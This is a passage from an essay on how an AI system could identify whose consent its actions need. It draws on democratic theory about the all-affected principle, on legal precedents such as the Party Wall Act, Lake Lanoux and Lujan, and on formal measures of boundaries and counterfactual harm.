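Bundling decisions helps when the same people gain from some actions and lose from others. *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes* (Angell and Huseby, 2020) describes three people facing three decisions. Each decision matters enormously to one of them, who wants a yes, and slightly to the other two, who want a no. Suppose a yes is worth 10 to the person who wants it and −1 to each of the others. If each person has a veto and the decisions come up separately, all three proposals fail. If they come up as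 a package, each person gains 10 and loses 2, so everyone has a reason to agree.

But whoever assembles the package can exploit this by adding a fourth action that benefits only themselves and leaves one of the three people 7 worse off. That person still gains 1 overall, and may accept the package rather than lose all of it.

It is also unclear which actions should be counted together. The greenhouse could count as one building, as part of a policy of taking water from the river, or as part of everything the AI does for the village. Proposers would want whichever description kept them below the threshold. American banks must report cash deposits of more than $10,000, and so many people split their deposits to avoid this that Congress made splitting them a crime. A similar ban would cover people who deliberately divide up a project, but not an AI that takes a thousand small actions for a thousand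 unrelated users.

It also wouldn't help if each action came from a different AI, as each press of the button comes from a different torturer. Someone would have to keep a running total of every person's small losses from all AIs. Each person might have an allowance of one dollar a year, so that AIs could freely take a hundred actions that each cost everyone one cent, but would need everyone's agreement for the next. Without a way to share out the allowance, frivolous actions in January could use it up and block valuable ones in June. Such an allowance is a limit on total harm, like a cap on pollution. It may well be a good idea, but someone has to choose its size, and 8 billion people won't choose it unanimously.

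Unless the effects of small actions are added up, people may never get the chance to refuse. Perry, in *Boundaries of Political Communities and the All-Affected Principle*, treats social norms as "decisions by accretion" because they give some people power over others even though nobody deliberately decided on them. Many small actions by AIs could change how people live in a similar way.

### Who draws the circle

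Someone also has to decide whom an action affects, and that decision affects people too. Suppose the 25 people who draw water from the farmer's stream have all agreed to the dam. The owners of a farm in the next valley then say that it would lower their water table, which the farmer denies. If the owners count as affected, they can stop the dam. Whether they count therefore matters a great deal to both sides, so the affected-only rule seems to require that the owners and the farmer agree on it, which they won't.

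The political theorist Frederick Whelan raised this problem for the all-affected principle in 1983. Before the affected people can decide anything, someone must decide who they are. If that decision also belongs to the people it affects, someone must first decide who those people are, and so on without end. Whelan concluded that democratic theory cannot settle disputes about who belongs to the group that decides.

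Arrhenius replies in *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered* that the question calls for a theory of which effects matter and an analysis of what each option would do, so nobody needs to settle it by a vote. Similarly, utilitarians think we should maximise wellbeing, but they don't use that principle to work out what wellbeing is.

This answers Whelan's logical point well, since no vote can change whether the dam lowers the water table. But an AI has to act on somebody's judgement, which may be mistaken or biased. Leaving ten objectors out of the affected set has the same result as overruling them. Arrhenius accepts that reasonable people will disagree about what counts as an effect. He considers holding a single vote, open to everyone, on a definition for all later decisions. He thinks this is impossible in practice but could still be an ideal to approximate.

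A similar regress arises for refusals. If one of the 25 vetoes the dam, the veto affects the farmer, who needed the water, so the farmer might seem entitled to a say in it. Arrhenius discusses the same puzzle about votes, since one person's vote can affect everybody else. He answers that control over one's own vote is a basic interest. He also shows that if people had a say in each other's votes in proportion to what they stood to gain or lose, they would just repeat the original vote. But if a refusal needed the agreement of everyone it affects, the farmer could veto the veto, and the rule would forbid both building the dam and refusing it. The rule therefore has to apply to the AI's actions but not to people's refusals.

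### Everyone who might be affected

In his reply to Whelan, Arrhenius assumes that careful analysis can establish whom a decision affects. Goodin questions this at the start of the argument that led him, in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives*, to a worldwide vote. To see how his argument applies here, suppose an AI has building machinery free for a week, and can either build the dam or repair a bridge that 300 people use in a distant town.

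1. Assume the all-affected principle.
2. If the AI builds the dam, it changes things only for the 25 people who use the stream. If it repairs the bridge, it changes things only for the 300 townspeople. So if being affected means that the outcome changes your situation, nobody can know who should take part until the decision is over.
3. Both groups plainly have an interest in the choice, whichever way it goes. So everyone whom any of the options would affect should have a say.
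4. But somebody chose those two options. Leaving out a third, such as digging a well in another village, affects the people who would have gained or lost from it. So a say should go to everyone whom any possible option would affect.
5. The machinery could have gone almost anywhere, as could almost any sum of money or hour of work. So almost everyone in the world should have a say in almost everything.

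Arrhenius would stop at the third step. On his account, a decision affects you if the options actually available differ in value for you. Suppose one policy is worth 10 to group X and −10 to group Y, while another is worth 5 to X and 0 to Y. Group Y has 10 units at stake whichever policy wins, so we can count it as affected before we know the outcome. We also don't need to include people who would have had something at stake only in some other choice.

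The affected-only rule stops even earlier, because the people it protects choose only between one proposal and no action. The 300 townspeople therefore can't veto the dam, even though they would have preferred the bridge. This keeps the set small, but it gives great power to whoever writes the proposals. If the AI writes them, it decides which options anyone can consider.

Goodin conceded that a worldwide vote on everything is impractical, and suggested looking for arrangements that come as close to it as possible. Lagerspetz objects that this defeats the purpose of the all-affected principle. People turned to it for a way to draw boundaries between decision-making groups. On Goodin's reading, the ideal has no boundaries, so any workable arrangement has to get them from somewhere else.

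A larger group is not always a better approximation of humanity. If all of humanity can't decide something, that doesn't necessarily mean a nation should decide it rather than a town, because whatever makes a worldwide decision impractical or wrong may also count against a national one.

Goodin thought it did no harm to include too many people. If a million people with nothing at stake join a vote that matters to only a thousand, about half of the million should vote each way and cancel each other out. Lagerspetz replies that people often vote out of prejudice or a wish to interfere in others' lives. The argument is weak even if the unaffected people vote at random, because their votes are unlikely to cancel exactly. With a million random votes, the typical gap between the two sides is about 1,000. Even if all thousand affected people voted the same way, they would lose about one time in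 six.

When each person has a veto, random refusals don't cancel out, so a million people refusing at random would block every proposal. Counting too many people as affected would stop the AI from acting, while counting too few would leave some people with no protection.

*Who Should Decide?* rejects any general principle and suggests a way out of the regress. Even with the candidates excluded, a university could let a whole department vote on a new lecturer or leave the choice to a committee, with or without outside experts. A full vote might make everyone feel they had chosen their colleague, but it could deadlock a divided department. The best arrangement depends on local circumstances and on what universities are for.

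The same reasoning could apply to choosing who decides whose agreement an AI's action requires. The decider needs to be accurate and independent of anyone who wants the action to go ahead. This suggests something like a court or an expert panel rather than the AI, the proposer or a vote.

Lagerspetz's fallback view is that being affected usually gives people a right to be heard, which might include a right to information, an appeal or a lawsuit. Here, the owners of the farm in the next valley could have a right to argue before the panel that the dam affects them, and a veto if the panel agrees. This ends the regress, because the panel doesn't need their agreement to rule against them. But someone has to appoint the panel, and some people will have to live with rulings they reject.

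Goodin (2011) later argued in *Democratically Binding* that an ideal world might have no limit on who votes, but should still limit what they vote about. For an AI, these limits would include rights such as the choice of a spouse, which other people could not vote on.

### Weighing votes by what people have at stake

Thresholds and circles both sort people into those who count and those who don't. In *Democracy and Proportionality*, Brighouse and Fleurbaey propose instead that people's power over a decision should be proportional to their stakes, meaning how much the choice between the options matters to their interests. Someone with a cent at stake would get very little power, so the rule would not need a threshold.

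They support the proposal with a simple theorem. Let Iᵢ(x) measure how well option x serves the interests of person i. In a choice between x and y, give that person a vote with the weight

wᵢ = |f(Iᵢ(x)) − f(Iᵢ(y))|

The function f can make a loss count for more when it falls on someone already badly off. If everyone votes for the option that serves them better, the votes for x add up to the gains from choosing x, and the votes for y add up to the losses. So x wins exactly when it has the higher total of f(Iᵢ) over everyone involved. The organisers need to know roughly how much each person has at stake, but not which option each person prefers, since people show that by voting.

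An action could cost everyone in the world a cent and divide a large gain equally among 10,000 people. The table shows what would happen under four rules if everyone followed their financial interest.

| Rule | Total gain of $50 million | Total gain of $100 million |
|---|---|---|
| Veto for anyone who loses anything | Blocked | Blocked |
| Veto for anyone who loses $1 or more | Allowed | Allowed |
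| One equal vote each | Blocked | Blocked |
| Votes weighted by money at stake | Blocked | Allowed |

Only the weighted vote distinguishes the action that does more good than harm from the one that doesn't. But suppose the action with the larger gain also destroys a family's $300,000 house. The votes against it now weigh $80.3 million, still less than the $100 million in favor, so the family loses a house that a veto would have let them keep.

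Vetoes can't be weighted by how much each person stands to lose, because any single refusal stops the action. Someone who would lose a cent has as much power as someone who would lose a house. A thousandth of a veto would mean something only if refusals were added together, which would make them votes. Brighouse and Fleurbaey point out that power is hard to divide finely in any small group. Under a simple voting rule with two voters, either one has all the power or both have equal power, so neither can have 70% of it.

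Still, as Arrhenius suggests, the size of an effect could determine what kind of power people get. Anyone facing a large loss might get a veto, while people facing smaller losses might get a weighted vote. The family could save their house, and small losses would still count. In practice, nobody would poll 8 billion people about losing a cent each, so an official or an AI would estimate the total. For small losses, the rule would become a comparison of costs and benefits. That seems better than ignoring them, but not everyone affected would be asked.

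Someone also has to measure the stakes. Lagerspetz objects that weighted voting assumes people already agree about which interests matter, how large the effects are and how to balance them fairly, when politics is largely an argument about these things. Judgments about stakes have favoured the wealthy in the past. Voters in Swedish and Finnish local elections once had between one and 100 votes each, depending on how much tax they paid, and defenders of such systems argued that public decisions affected people with property more.

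Brighouse and Fleurbaey would measure stakes by a theory of social justice rather than by money, and their theory could give priority to the worst off. Angell and Huseby reject that adjustment but deny that their own version would let the rich dominate. They think weights should protect people's control over their own lives, so a poor community's interest in a place central to its way of life could outweigh a billionaire's investment.

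Angell and Huseby also discuss a rival scheme by Goodin and Ana Tanasoca, in which everyone gets the same total voting power and divides it among the decisions that affect them. A version for vetoes might allow each person ten refusals a year, which would give people a reason to let trivial matters pass. But anyone who faced eleven serious threats in a year would be unable to refuse the last one, and people near a large AI project might well face that many.

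A veto is also dangerous when doing nothing is the worst option. Suppose an AI can rescue five people from one sinking boat or one person from another, but not both. If each of the six can veto a rescue that leaves them behind, they may all drown. The philosopher Tim Henning argues that in such cases the people at risk have a claim to a say, and that the rescuer should do what they would decide if each had an equal vote. If they all vote to save themselves, the rescuer saves the five without having to add up anyone's losses.

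### Those who cannot answer

All these arrangements work only if the affected parties can say yes or no, which a baby, a cow or someone born in 2400 can't do. If the AI still needed their agreement, it could do almost nothing, but if it could ignore them, they would have no protection.

Tännsjö, in *Future People, the All Affected Principle*, argues that people several generations from now don't belong in the affected set. Any major policy affects which children people conceive, as the greenhouse's lorries would. Tännsjö quotes Parfit's estimate that three centuries after a community chooses a policy, nobody living there would have existed under a different one. Suppose we dispose of nuclear waste carelessly, and people in 2400 have lives that are worse than ours but still worth living. Our carelessness hasn't made them worse off, because if we had been careful, other people would have existed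 instead.

Tännsjö thinks this helps the all-affected principle, since nobody can invite the unborn to vote. But it is a problem for the affected-only rule, because an AI could ruin the distant future without affecting anyone who lives then. Tännsjö agrees that careless disposal would be wrong, even though it would be wrong for nobody in particular. The argument also has the odd consequence that a small act can harm people in the distant future while a far larger one might not. Someone who hides a can of poisoned food that kills a person centuries later has harmed that person, because hiding a can hardly changes who is born. A superintelligence that remade the economy might harm nobody in the distant future, however badly it treated the planet, because it would change who is born almost everywhere.

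One response is to let a guardian answer for anyone who can't. Brighouse and Fleurbaey think everyone's interests deserve representation in proportion to their stakes, including those of people who can't represent themselves. Children would gain power as they become more competent, and trustees would hold the rest. The trustees needn't always be the parents, since the state and its teachers already share control over education. On major political questions, Brighouse and Fleurbaey would have the whole electorate share in representing children.

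A veto can't be shared so widely, because each additional holder could block the action. A child's veto would have to go to one or two people, usually the parents, and would do little to protect the child if the parents were the danger, as they might be in a closed community.

Guardians for future people face worse problems. Arrhenius, in a chapter of *Studies on the boundary problem in democratic theory* (Bowman, 2022), imagines "guardian angels" who vote on behalf of future people, with each vote weighted by that person's stake. If existing counts as a stake, the angels and the living together will always choose the future with the greatest total wellbeing. Ten billion people whose lives are worth 100 units each would lose to just over a trillion people whose lives are worth one unit each. Philosophers call this the Repugnant Conclusion, though Tännsjö accepts it. If existing doesn't count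 as a stake, the angels of people who would live in only one of two possible futures have no reason to prefer either, so the choice falls to people alive now and any others who would exist in both.

With vetoes, letting existence count would be hopeless. Nearly every action prevents some possible person from being born, so some angel would always refuse.

Another option is to presume consent, as doctors do when they operate on an unconscious patient. This is reasonable when nearly everyone would want the operation, waiting would be dangerous, and the patient can complain later. People in 2400 can't complain to us, and presuming their consent would permit almost anything. Tännsjö points out that whichever policy we choose, representatives of the people it produces will report that they are happy with it, as long as their lives are worth living. Presumed consent is no better for animals. Researchers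 can learn which of two cages a hen prefers by letting it choose, but its choice doesn't show that it agrees to live in a cage.

Designers could instead set fixed protections, which limit what an AI may do regardless of what anyone agrees to. A rule against leaving waste that will poison whoever lives nearby protects people in 2400, even though no one knows who they will be. A rule against cruelty protects a cow without anyone having to guess what it would agree to. Such rules can be too rigid. For example, a ban on doing anything irreversible to a child would rule out heart surgery. Designers would also be imposing answers to contested questions, such as what counts as cruelty, which farmers and vegetarians disagree about.

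Guardians therefore seem best for children, with fixed limits on what the guardians may accept. For animals and distant generations, we probably have to rely mainly on fixed protections, because a guardian with a veto could stop nearly everything. For example, digging the foundations of a greenhouse kills worms and perhaps a few voles.

Digital minds, meaning software with experiences or interests of its own, may never exist. In the same collection, Beckman and Hultin Rosenberg argue that an AI would qualify for a say in democratic decisions only if it could act as an agent and had interests that mattered for their own sake, and they are unsure whether any AI ever will. Unlike a cow, a digital mind might be able to answer for itself, but its maker could have designed the answer. A company could build one that agreed to everything, or one that objected to a rival's plans. The company might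 need millions of them to change the result of a majority vote, but only one under the affected-only rule.

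## How existing law identifies affected people

Courts, surveyors and governments regularly decide whom a project affects without a general theory of which effects matter. Most legal systems rely on rough tests that are easy to apply, such as distance from the project or a list of dangerous activities. People who qualify usually get notice and a chance to object, and sometimes money, but they seldom get a veto.

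### Digging near a neighbour's house

The *Party Wall etc. Act 1996*, which applies in England and Wales, covers building work at or near the boundary between two properties. Anyone who wants to dig near a neighbour's building must give the neighbour notice in either of these situations:

- The hole will come within three metres of the building, measured horizontally, and will go deeper than the bottom of its foundations.
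- The hole will come within six metres and will cut through an imaginary plane that slopes down at 45 degrees from the bottom of the foundations at the outer wall.

Suppose a house on level ground has foundations one metre deep. A trench 1.5 metres deep requires notice if it is two metres from the house, but not if it is four metres away. At four metres the sloping plane is five metres below the surface, so only a hole deeper than that would require notice. The plane is a rough guide to which soil holds the house up. Nobody has to show that the digging would cause damage, and an owner seven metres away gets no notice even if the digging would damage their house.

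The builder must send the notice, with plans, at least a month before starting. If the neighbour doesn't agree within 14 days, the Act treats them as having objected, so someone who is on holiday or doesn't understand the letter keeps their protection.

But an objection sends the matter to surveyors rather than stopping the work. The two owners can agree on one surveyor, or each can appoint their own, and those two select a third. If the neighbour won't appoint a surveyor, the builder can appoint one for them. The surveyors then decide whether the work may go ahead, when and how, and either owner has 14 days to appeal to a county court. The neighbour can require the builder to strengthen the foundations at the builder's expense, and the builder must pay for any damage. An occupier who knowingly refuses to let the builder in for work the Act permits commits an offence.

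The Act gives neighbours a veto in two cases. A builder can't put a shared wall across the boundary without the neighbour's consent, and can't place foundations reinforced with beams or rods under the neighbour's land without written consent. In both cases the builder would be permanently using the neighbour's land. However, a builder who puts a new wall entirely on their own side may extend ordinary footings under the neighbour's land without consent if the wall needs them.

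The Act protects owners much better than other people. Tenants who rent from year to year, or for shorter periods, don't count as owners. They can claim compensation for damage, but they get no notice of the digging and no surveyor, even if they live next to it.

### Projects on indigenous land

The *United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples* (2007) extends the idea of a veto over one's own land to whole peoples. Its standard is free, prior and informed consent, which means that a people agrees without pressure, before a project starts and with full information about it.

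The Declaration is not legally binding in itself, and its wording varies in strength. Under Article 32, states should consult indigenous peoples about projects in general "in order to obtain" their consent, which leaves open what happens if they refuse. Under Article 29, which is firmer, nobody should store or dispose of hazardous waste on indigenous land without consent.

A Canadian case about nuclear waste has tested the firmer wording. In January 2024 Canada's nuclear regulator approved a disposal site at Chalk River, Ontario, in the traditional territory of the Kebaowek First Nation. The First Nation challenged the approval, and in 2025 the Federal Court sent the decision back because the regulator had failed to consider the Declaration. But the judge described consent as a "right to a robust process" rather than to any particular outcome, as the law firm Fasken explains in *The Federal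 Court finds that FPIC is not a veto* (2025). *UNDRIP at the Federal Court*, a commentary published by Mondaq, warned that the ruling could be a serious step backwards because it turned a right to consent into a right to fuller consultation.

The First Nation lost even that right on appeal. Mach (2026) reports in *UNDRIP does not automatically prevail when inconsistent with Canadian law* that the Federal Court of Appeal unanimously upheld the regulator's original approval in October 2026. The judges held that the Declaration does not automatically override Canadian law, and that Parliament must resolve any conflict between the two in consultation with indigenous peoples. By mid-November the First Nation had turned to the Supreme Court of Canada, according to First Peoples Law (2026).

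The facts also show why judges hesitate to grant a veto here. Most of the waste is already at Chalk River, so refusing the new site would not remove it. The First Nation could reply that it never agreed to the laboratories either, and has been unable to use the land since the 1940s. So a veto can also leave in place an earlier decision made without asking the people it affected.

In *Haida Nation v. British Columbia* (2004), the Supreme Court of Canada held that governments must consult an Indigenous people more deeply when its claim to the land is stronger and the project could do more harm, but that a people which hasn't yet proved its claim has no veto. In *Saramaka People v. Suriname* (2007), the Inter-American Court of Human Rights went further, holding that a large project with a major impact on a people's territory needs its consent, while smaller projects need only consultation. Both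 courts let the size of an effect determine what kind of power people get, as Arrhenius suggests for democratic decisions.

The Philippines wrote the consent standard into a statute in 1997, as Denetclaw notes. The statute defines consent as the consensus of all members of the community, reached under the community's own customs. This definition is close to the affected-only rule. *FPIC in focus* (Zillmann, Moffatt and Lavell, 2025) reports that Australia has not put the Declaration into domestic law.

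In July 2026 British Columbia signed an agreement with the Simpcw First Nation about a proposed open-pit copper mine. According to Bennett Jones' *BC Signs DRIPA Agreement Requiring Simpcw Consent for Yellowhead Copper Project* (2026), the mine can't go ahead inside a mapped area unless the Simpcw consent. This is a true veto, and the agreement specifies in advance who holds it and where it applies. The Simpcw carry out their own assessment alongside the province's. The mining company took part in discussions about the agreement but did not sign it.

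Earlier agreements of this type let the Tahltan, another First Nation in the province, decide whether to consent to two mine projects. They consented to both in 2026. One consent came with 38 legally binding conditions, and the Tahltan helped write 12 new conditions for the other mine. This suggests people with a veto may use it to improve a project rather than stop it. But two cases are not much evidence, and both projects revived or expanded existing mines.

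These vetoes belong to a people as a whole, which makes agreement far easier to reach than if every member held one. But it also means that the others can overrule a member who opposes the mine, and that a company needs to win over only a few leaders. Amnesty International, in *Indigenous Peoples, FPIC, Business & Human Rights* (2025), reports that indigenous peoples' representative institutions have faced manipulation, and that consultations often don't genuinely aim at consent.

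### Effects across a border

Lake Lanoux is in the French Pyrenees. Its water naturally flows into the River Carol, which runs through France for about 25 kilometres before entering Spain, where it irrigates farms. France wanted to dam the lake, raise its capacity from 17 to 70 million cubic metres, and send the water down the other side of the mountains to generate electricity. France would return the same amount of water to the Carol through a tunnel before the river reached Spanish users. Spain said France needed its agreement for the project.

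The arbitral tribunal in *Lake Lanoux (France v. Spain)* (1957) ruled that France did not need Spain's agreement before carrying out works affecting a river the two countries shared. An 1866 agreement between them required notice of any works that might change the course or volume of a shared river, but did not mention consent. The tribunal reasoned that a "right of veto" would let one state stop another from exercising control over its own territory, and it would accept such a restriction only on clear and convincing evidence. It also found no general rule of international law requiring prior agreement.

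Spain still had considerable rights. The tribunal held that France couldn't avoid notifying Spain by claiming that its works were harmless, because the state that may suffer the effects is the "sole judge of its interests". France also had to consider every Spanish interest the works might affect, even those that no legal right protected, and try to satisfy them as far as its own interests allowed. It could not break off talks without good reason or systematically ignore Spain's proposals. But France could build if it had negotiated in good faith and given Spanish interests a reasonable place in its plan.

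The tribunal defined the right to be heard broadly and let people outside France say whether it covered them. This can work because an exaggerated claim leads only to a discussion, whereas the prospect of a veto would have given Spain a strong reason to exaggerate.

France's offers improved over the years. It first proposed to pay compensation without returning any water, then to return some of it, and then all of it. In 1956 it offered to time the flow to suit Spanish irrigation and keep a reserve for dry years. Spain rejected this because it would not accept any diversion. The history suggests that negotiation can protect people who can't refuse. But France made these offers before the ruling, when it couldn't be sure that Spain had no veto, so they don't clearly show what a right to be heard achieves without a veto.

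Because France would return all the water, the tribunal didn't have to decide what Spain could do about a project that would seriously harm it.

The United Nations' *Convention on Environmental Impact Assessment in a Transboundary Context* (1991), known as the Espoo Convention, made notice and consultation a standard procedure. It came into force in 1997 and has 45 parties. The procedure applies to projects that are on a list of activities, such as oil refineries, nuclear power stations and large dams, and are likely to cause significant harm across a border. The state where the project would take place must notify any state that it thinks may be affected, no later than it informs its own public. The notifying state must have an environmental assessment carried out before it authorises the project, and must consult the affected state about the results.

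The state planning the project first judges who is affected, which tempts it to notify nobody. A state that thinks it should have received notice can ask for a commission of inquiry. Each side appoints one expert, and those two choose a third. In 2006 the first such commission found that a shipping canal in Ukraine's part of the Danube delta was likely to cause significant harm in Romania.

If the affected state still objects after consultation, the other state may approve the project anyway, but it must take the objections into account and explain its decision. The list also omits some projects that affect another state, such as a large greenhouse that drains a river across the border. The two states can agree to treat an unlisted project as if it were listed.

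### Harm on another continent

American courts use a test with no distances or lists. To bring a case in federal court, a person must have "standing", a sufficient personal stake in the dispute. In *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), the U.S. Supreme Court set out the three things this requires:

1. The person has suffered, or is about to suffer, a concrete injury to a legally protected interest of their own.
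2. The conduct they complain about caused the injury.
3. A ruling in their favour would probably remedy it.

The case concerned a law requiring federal agencies to consult the government's wildlife officials before doing anything that might endanger a threatened species. The government had decided that the requirement didn't apply to projects abroad. Defenders of Wildlife, a conservation group, sued. Two of its members had travelled to Egypt and Sri Lanka, and said American-funded projects there threatened crocodiles, elephants and leopards that they hoped to return and see.

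The Court accepted that wanting to see an animal, even for purely aesthetic reasons, is an interest the law can protect. But the two women had no definite plans to go back, and a hope of returning "some day" did not make the injury imminent. Justice Blackmun objected in dissent that they could have met the requirement by buying plane tickets. The Court also rejected broader theories, including one that would have let anyone who studied or worked with an endangered species anywhere in the world sue over a threat to it.

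Four of the nine justices in *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* also thought the case failed because a ruling for the plaintiffs might not remedy their harm. American money paid for less than a tenth of the Sri Lankan project, so cutting it off might not have saved any elephants. The same reasoning would protect each of Parfit's thousand torturers, since stopping any one of them would make no noticeable difference to the victims.

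This test would probably give standing to the neighbour who looks at the greenhouse every day, but not to the religious group. A person whose only complaint is that the government is breaking the law has no standing, however strongly they feel. People who say they are affected must also prove it, which the Supreme Court noted is harder when the government is regulating somebody else. Most people covered by the affected-only rule would be bystanders rather than the people the AI is working for, so a similar burden of proof would exclude many of those the rule is meant to protect.

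Someone with standing gets a hearing before a judge, but the judge will let lawful conduct continue even if it badly injures that person.

### How the laws compare

| Law | Trigger | Who decides whether it applies | What affected people get | If they refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party Wall Act, for digging | Distance and depth | The builder in the first instance, then surveyors or a court | Notice, protective work and compensation | Surveyors set the terms |
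| Indigenous consent in Canadian courts | Possible harm to a people's rights | The government, then courts | Consultation | The project may go ahead |
| Simpcw agreement | A named mine inside a mapped area | The province and the Simpcw, in advance | A veto | The mine can't go ahead there |
| Lake Lanoux ruling | Possible change to a shared river | The downstream state, for notice | Notice and negotiation in good faith | The upstream state may build |
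| Espoo Convention | A listed activity likely to cause significant harm abroad | The state planning it, then an inquiry | Notice, an assessment and consultation | The state planning it decides |
| *Lujan* | Concrete injury, causation and remedy | A judge | A court hearing | The judge stops only unlawful conduct |

The vetoes in these examples depend on a prior claim to a particular piece of land, as the rights test would suggest. People whose interests are at stake but who have no such claim get at most a hearing. An AI could use the same division, with a large group of people it must inform and listen to and a smaller group who can stop it. This would be much more practical than the pure affected-only rule, but people without a veto would have to rely on the AI's willingness to listen.

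### Which reasons would also apply to an AI

The law uses rough tests partly because good predictions are expensive. Measuring three metres takes a minute, but working out how far a particular trench would shift a particular wall takes an engineer and a soil survey. A powerful AI might do this for every house in the street at almost no cost. It could then notify only the owners whose walls would crack, even if one of them is seven metres away and an unaffected neighbour is two metres away.

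Rough tests would still have the advantage of being easier to check. A neighbour with a tape measure can often tell whether they should have received a notice, but hardly anyone could check an AI's model of the soil. Being able to check matters more if the same AI also plans to dig. It may be best to keep simple distances as a minimum, so that the AI must ask everyone within them and can use its predictions only to add people.

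The law's deadlines also reflect human limits, mostly those of the person who receives the notice. An AI could draw up plans in seconds, but a neighbour would still need their fortnight to read them and get advice.

Better information about physical effects would not remove the danger of paralysis. A neighbour with a veto could still hold out for payment, even if everyone knew exactly what the digging would do. Disagreements of principle would also remain. Spain turned down extra water in dry years because it objected to the diversion itself, and a perfect forecast of the river's flow would not have changed that.

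The law also refuses vetoes because the people proposing a project have claims too. The Lake Lanoux tribunal started from France's authority over French territory, and English law lets owners build on their land. A farmer who asks an AI to dam a stream can appeal to the same principle. An AI that proposes a dam unprompted has no land or people of its own, so it has a much weaker claim to override anyone who refuses.

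The *Lujan* decision rests partly on the separation of powers. The Court thought people with a general objection to government policy should take it to Congress and the president, whom they can vote out, rather than to judges. That is a fair answer where elected officials control what an AI does, but elsewhere people with general objections would have nowhere to take them.

The law can also grant few vetoes because it can correct mistakes afterwards. Spain had worried that the new works would physically enable France to cut off the river, whatever France promised. The tribunal answered that the law does not presume bad faith, and that no rule forbids a state from acquiring the means to harm its neighbour. It added that France would damage its own farms by drying up the Carol, and would expose itself to "formidable reprisals" along the whole border.

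Little of this would reassure people affected by a superintelligence. Nobody can yet reliably establish that such a system is acting in good faith, and it might have no property to lose and no retaliation to fear. Surveyors can approve a basement over a neighbour's objections because a court can overturn their decision and make the builder pay for any damage. If no court could overrule the AI, the people it affects would have much more reason to insist on a veto before it acts, although a veto would protect them only if someone could make the AI obey it.

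## Measuring an AI's effects on other people

If an AI must ask everyone its action would affect, it first has to work out who they are. Researchers have proposed several quantities that an AI could calculate from a model of the world, mostly hoping to train AIs that cause fewer side effects. Some measure whether an action bypasses a person's own decisions, some whether it leaves the person worse off, and some whether it reduces the person's control over their surroundings.

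### Getting past a person's boundary

Andrew Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, proposed a mathematical definition of the boundary around a living system, which could be a cell, a person or a country. For a person, it divides the world into four parts:

- V, the person's interior, such as their organs and thoughts
- A, their actions, meaning the parts of the boundary that the interior mainly controls, such as speech and movement
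- P, their perceptions, meaning the parts of the boundary that the environment mainly controls, such as the light reaching their eyes
- E, the environment, which is everything else, including any AI

If the boundary is intact, the environment influences the interior only through the person's perceptions. Critch calls influence that gets in any other way infiltration, and measures it as

Infiltration = Aggₜ I( (Vₜ₊₁, Aₜ₊₁) ; Eₜ | Vₜ, Aₜ, Pₜ )

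The letter I stands for mutual information, which is how much learning one thing reduces your uncertainty about another. Learning the result of a fair coin toss gives you one bit. The vertical bar means "given what you already know". For an observer who knows a person's interior, actions and perceptions at one moment, the formula measures how much also knowing the environment would improve their prediction of the person's interior and actions at the next. "Agg" combines all the moments into one number, for instance by averaging them or taking the highest.

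Suppose a machine tosses a coin every second. If the machine shows the result on a screen and the person chooses to raise a hand for heads, infiltration is zero, because an observer who knows what the person sees learns nothing more from the coin. If the machine instead moves the hand through an electrode in the person's brain, the coin determines what the hand does, and an observer can't predict this from the person's thoughts and perceptions, so infiltration is one bit per second.

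Critch thinks people with different values might agree to respect boundaries, because anyone can use the same mathematics to check whether something has crossed one. That would be an advantage over tests that depend on what counts as an interest or a right.

A boundary can be crossed without being violated. Critch imagines two single-celled organisms, Alex and Bailey, that open their membranes to exchange DNA. If each opens through its own decision-making process, the DNA crosses both boundaries without violating either. Surgery on a patient who agrees to it is similar. But the formula has no term for agreement, and a scalpel changes the patient's interior directly with or without consent. *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets*, a simplified account of Critch's idea, defines a violation solely as infiltration, which would make all surgery a violation. The affected-only rule could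 avoid this by using infiltration only to identify the people an AI must ask.

A measure that ignores influence through the senses would miss many of an AI's effects on other people. A scammer on the telephone reaches the victim's mind through the ears, so even a perfectly persuasive lie would score zero. A commenter on *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* wrote that knowing an attacker can reach you only through your senses doesn't help much. The commenter thought a person surrounded by an unfriendly superintelligence might have to "go completely blind for a very long time" to be safe.

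Damming the stream also scores zero. The villagers see their empty buckets, and their growing thirst follows from the state of their bodies, so the environment adds nothing to the prediction. Someone could instead draw the boundary around a whole farm, since Critch counts fences and national borders as boundaries. But they would then have to decide whose boundary the stream lies inside, which means settling the old dispute about who owns the water.

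The score is also a poor measure of how serious an effect is. A machine that tosses a coin to decide whether to stop someone's heart causes one bit of infiltration, and so does a machine that tosses a coin to decide whether to twitch their finger. Either score would be close to zero if averaged over a year.

A later criticism is that the measure should rest on interventions (what would happen if someone changed part of the world) rather than on patterns in how the world usually behaves. Mutual information depends on variation. If the electrode holds the person's hand down at every moment in every history the calculation includes, its state never changes, so an observer learns nothing from it and complete control scores zero. Asking how the hand would move if someone switched the electrode off gives the right answer. This requires a causal model, which describes how each part of the world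 would respond to a change in another.

Even with such a model, the measure would be hard to apply. Critch's variables describe the world in full detail, so an AI could only approximate them. People also move, eat and breathe, so the boundary between a person and their environment keeps changing.

### Leaving people worse off

Causal models can also show whether an action leaves someone worse off than they would otherwise have been, which covers the trickster and the dam. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, proposed what they describe as the first statistical definition of harm. The expected harm of an action a to a person is

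h(a) = average of max(0, U(ā) − U(a))

Here U(a) is how well off the person ends up after the action, and U(ā) is how well off the same person would have been, in the same circumstances, if the AI had taken a default action ā. Replacing negative numbers with zero ensures that a possible gain doesn't cancel a possible loss. To calculate the harm to each person, the AI needs a causal model, a default action, and an account of what makes that person's life go well. Anyone whose harm is above zero could count as affected.

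Richens and colleagues illustrate the definition with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Of every 100 patients, Treatment 1 cures 60 and does nothing for the other 40, of whom 20 die. Treatment 2 cures 80 and kills 20. Each treatment leaves 80 survivors, but doctors prefer Treatment 1. If survival is worth 1, death is worth 0 and the default is no treatment, the expected harm of Treatment 1 is zero, because everyone who dies after it would have died anyway. The expected harm of Treatment 2 is 0.1, because 10 of the 20 people it kills would have recovered without it.

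An AI can use this number to limit harm without a veto, by subtracting a multiple of the expected harm from the expected benefit of each action. Richens and colleagues tested this on a model of dosing for the antipsychotic aripiprazole, built from clinical trial data. A somewhat lower dose than the most effective one reduced expected harm by 90% and the benefit by only 2%. They also proved that an AI that scores only outcomes, and never considers what would have happened otherwise, will do needless harm after some changes in its environment.

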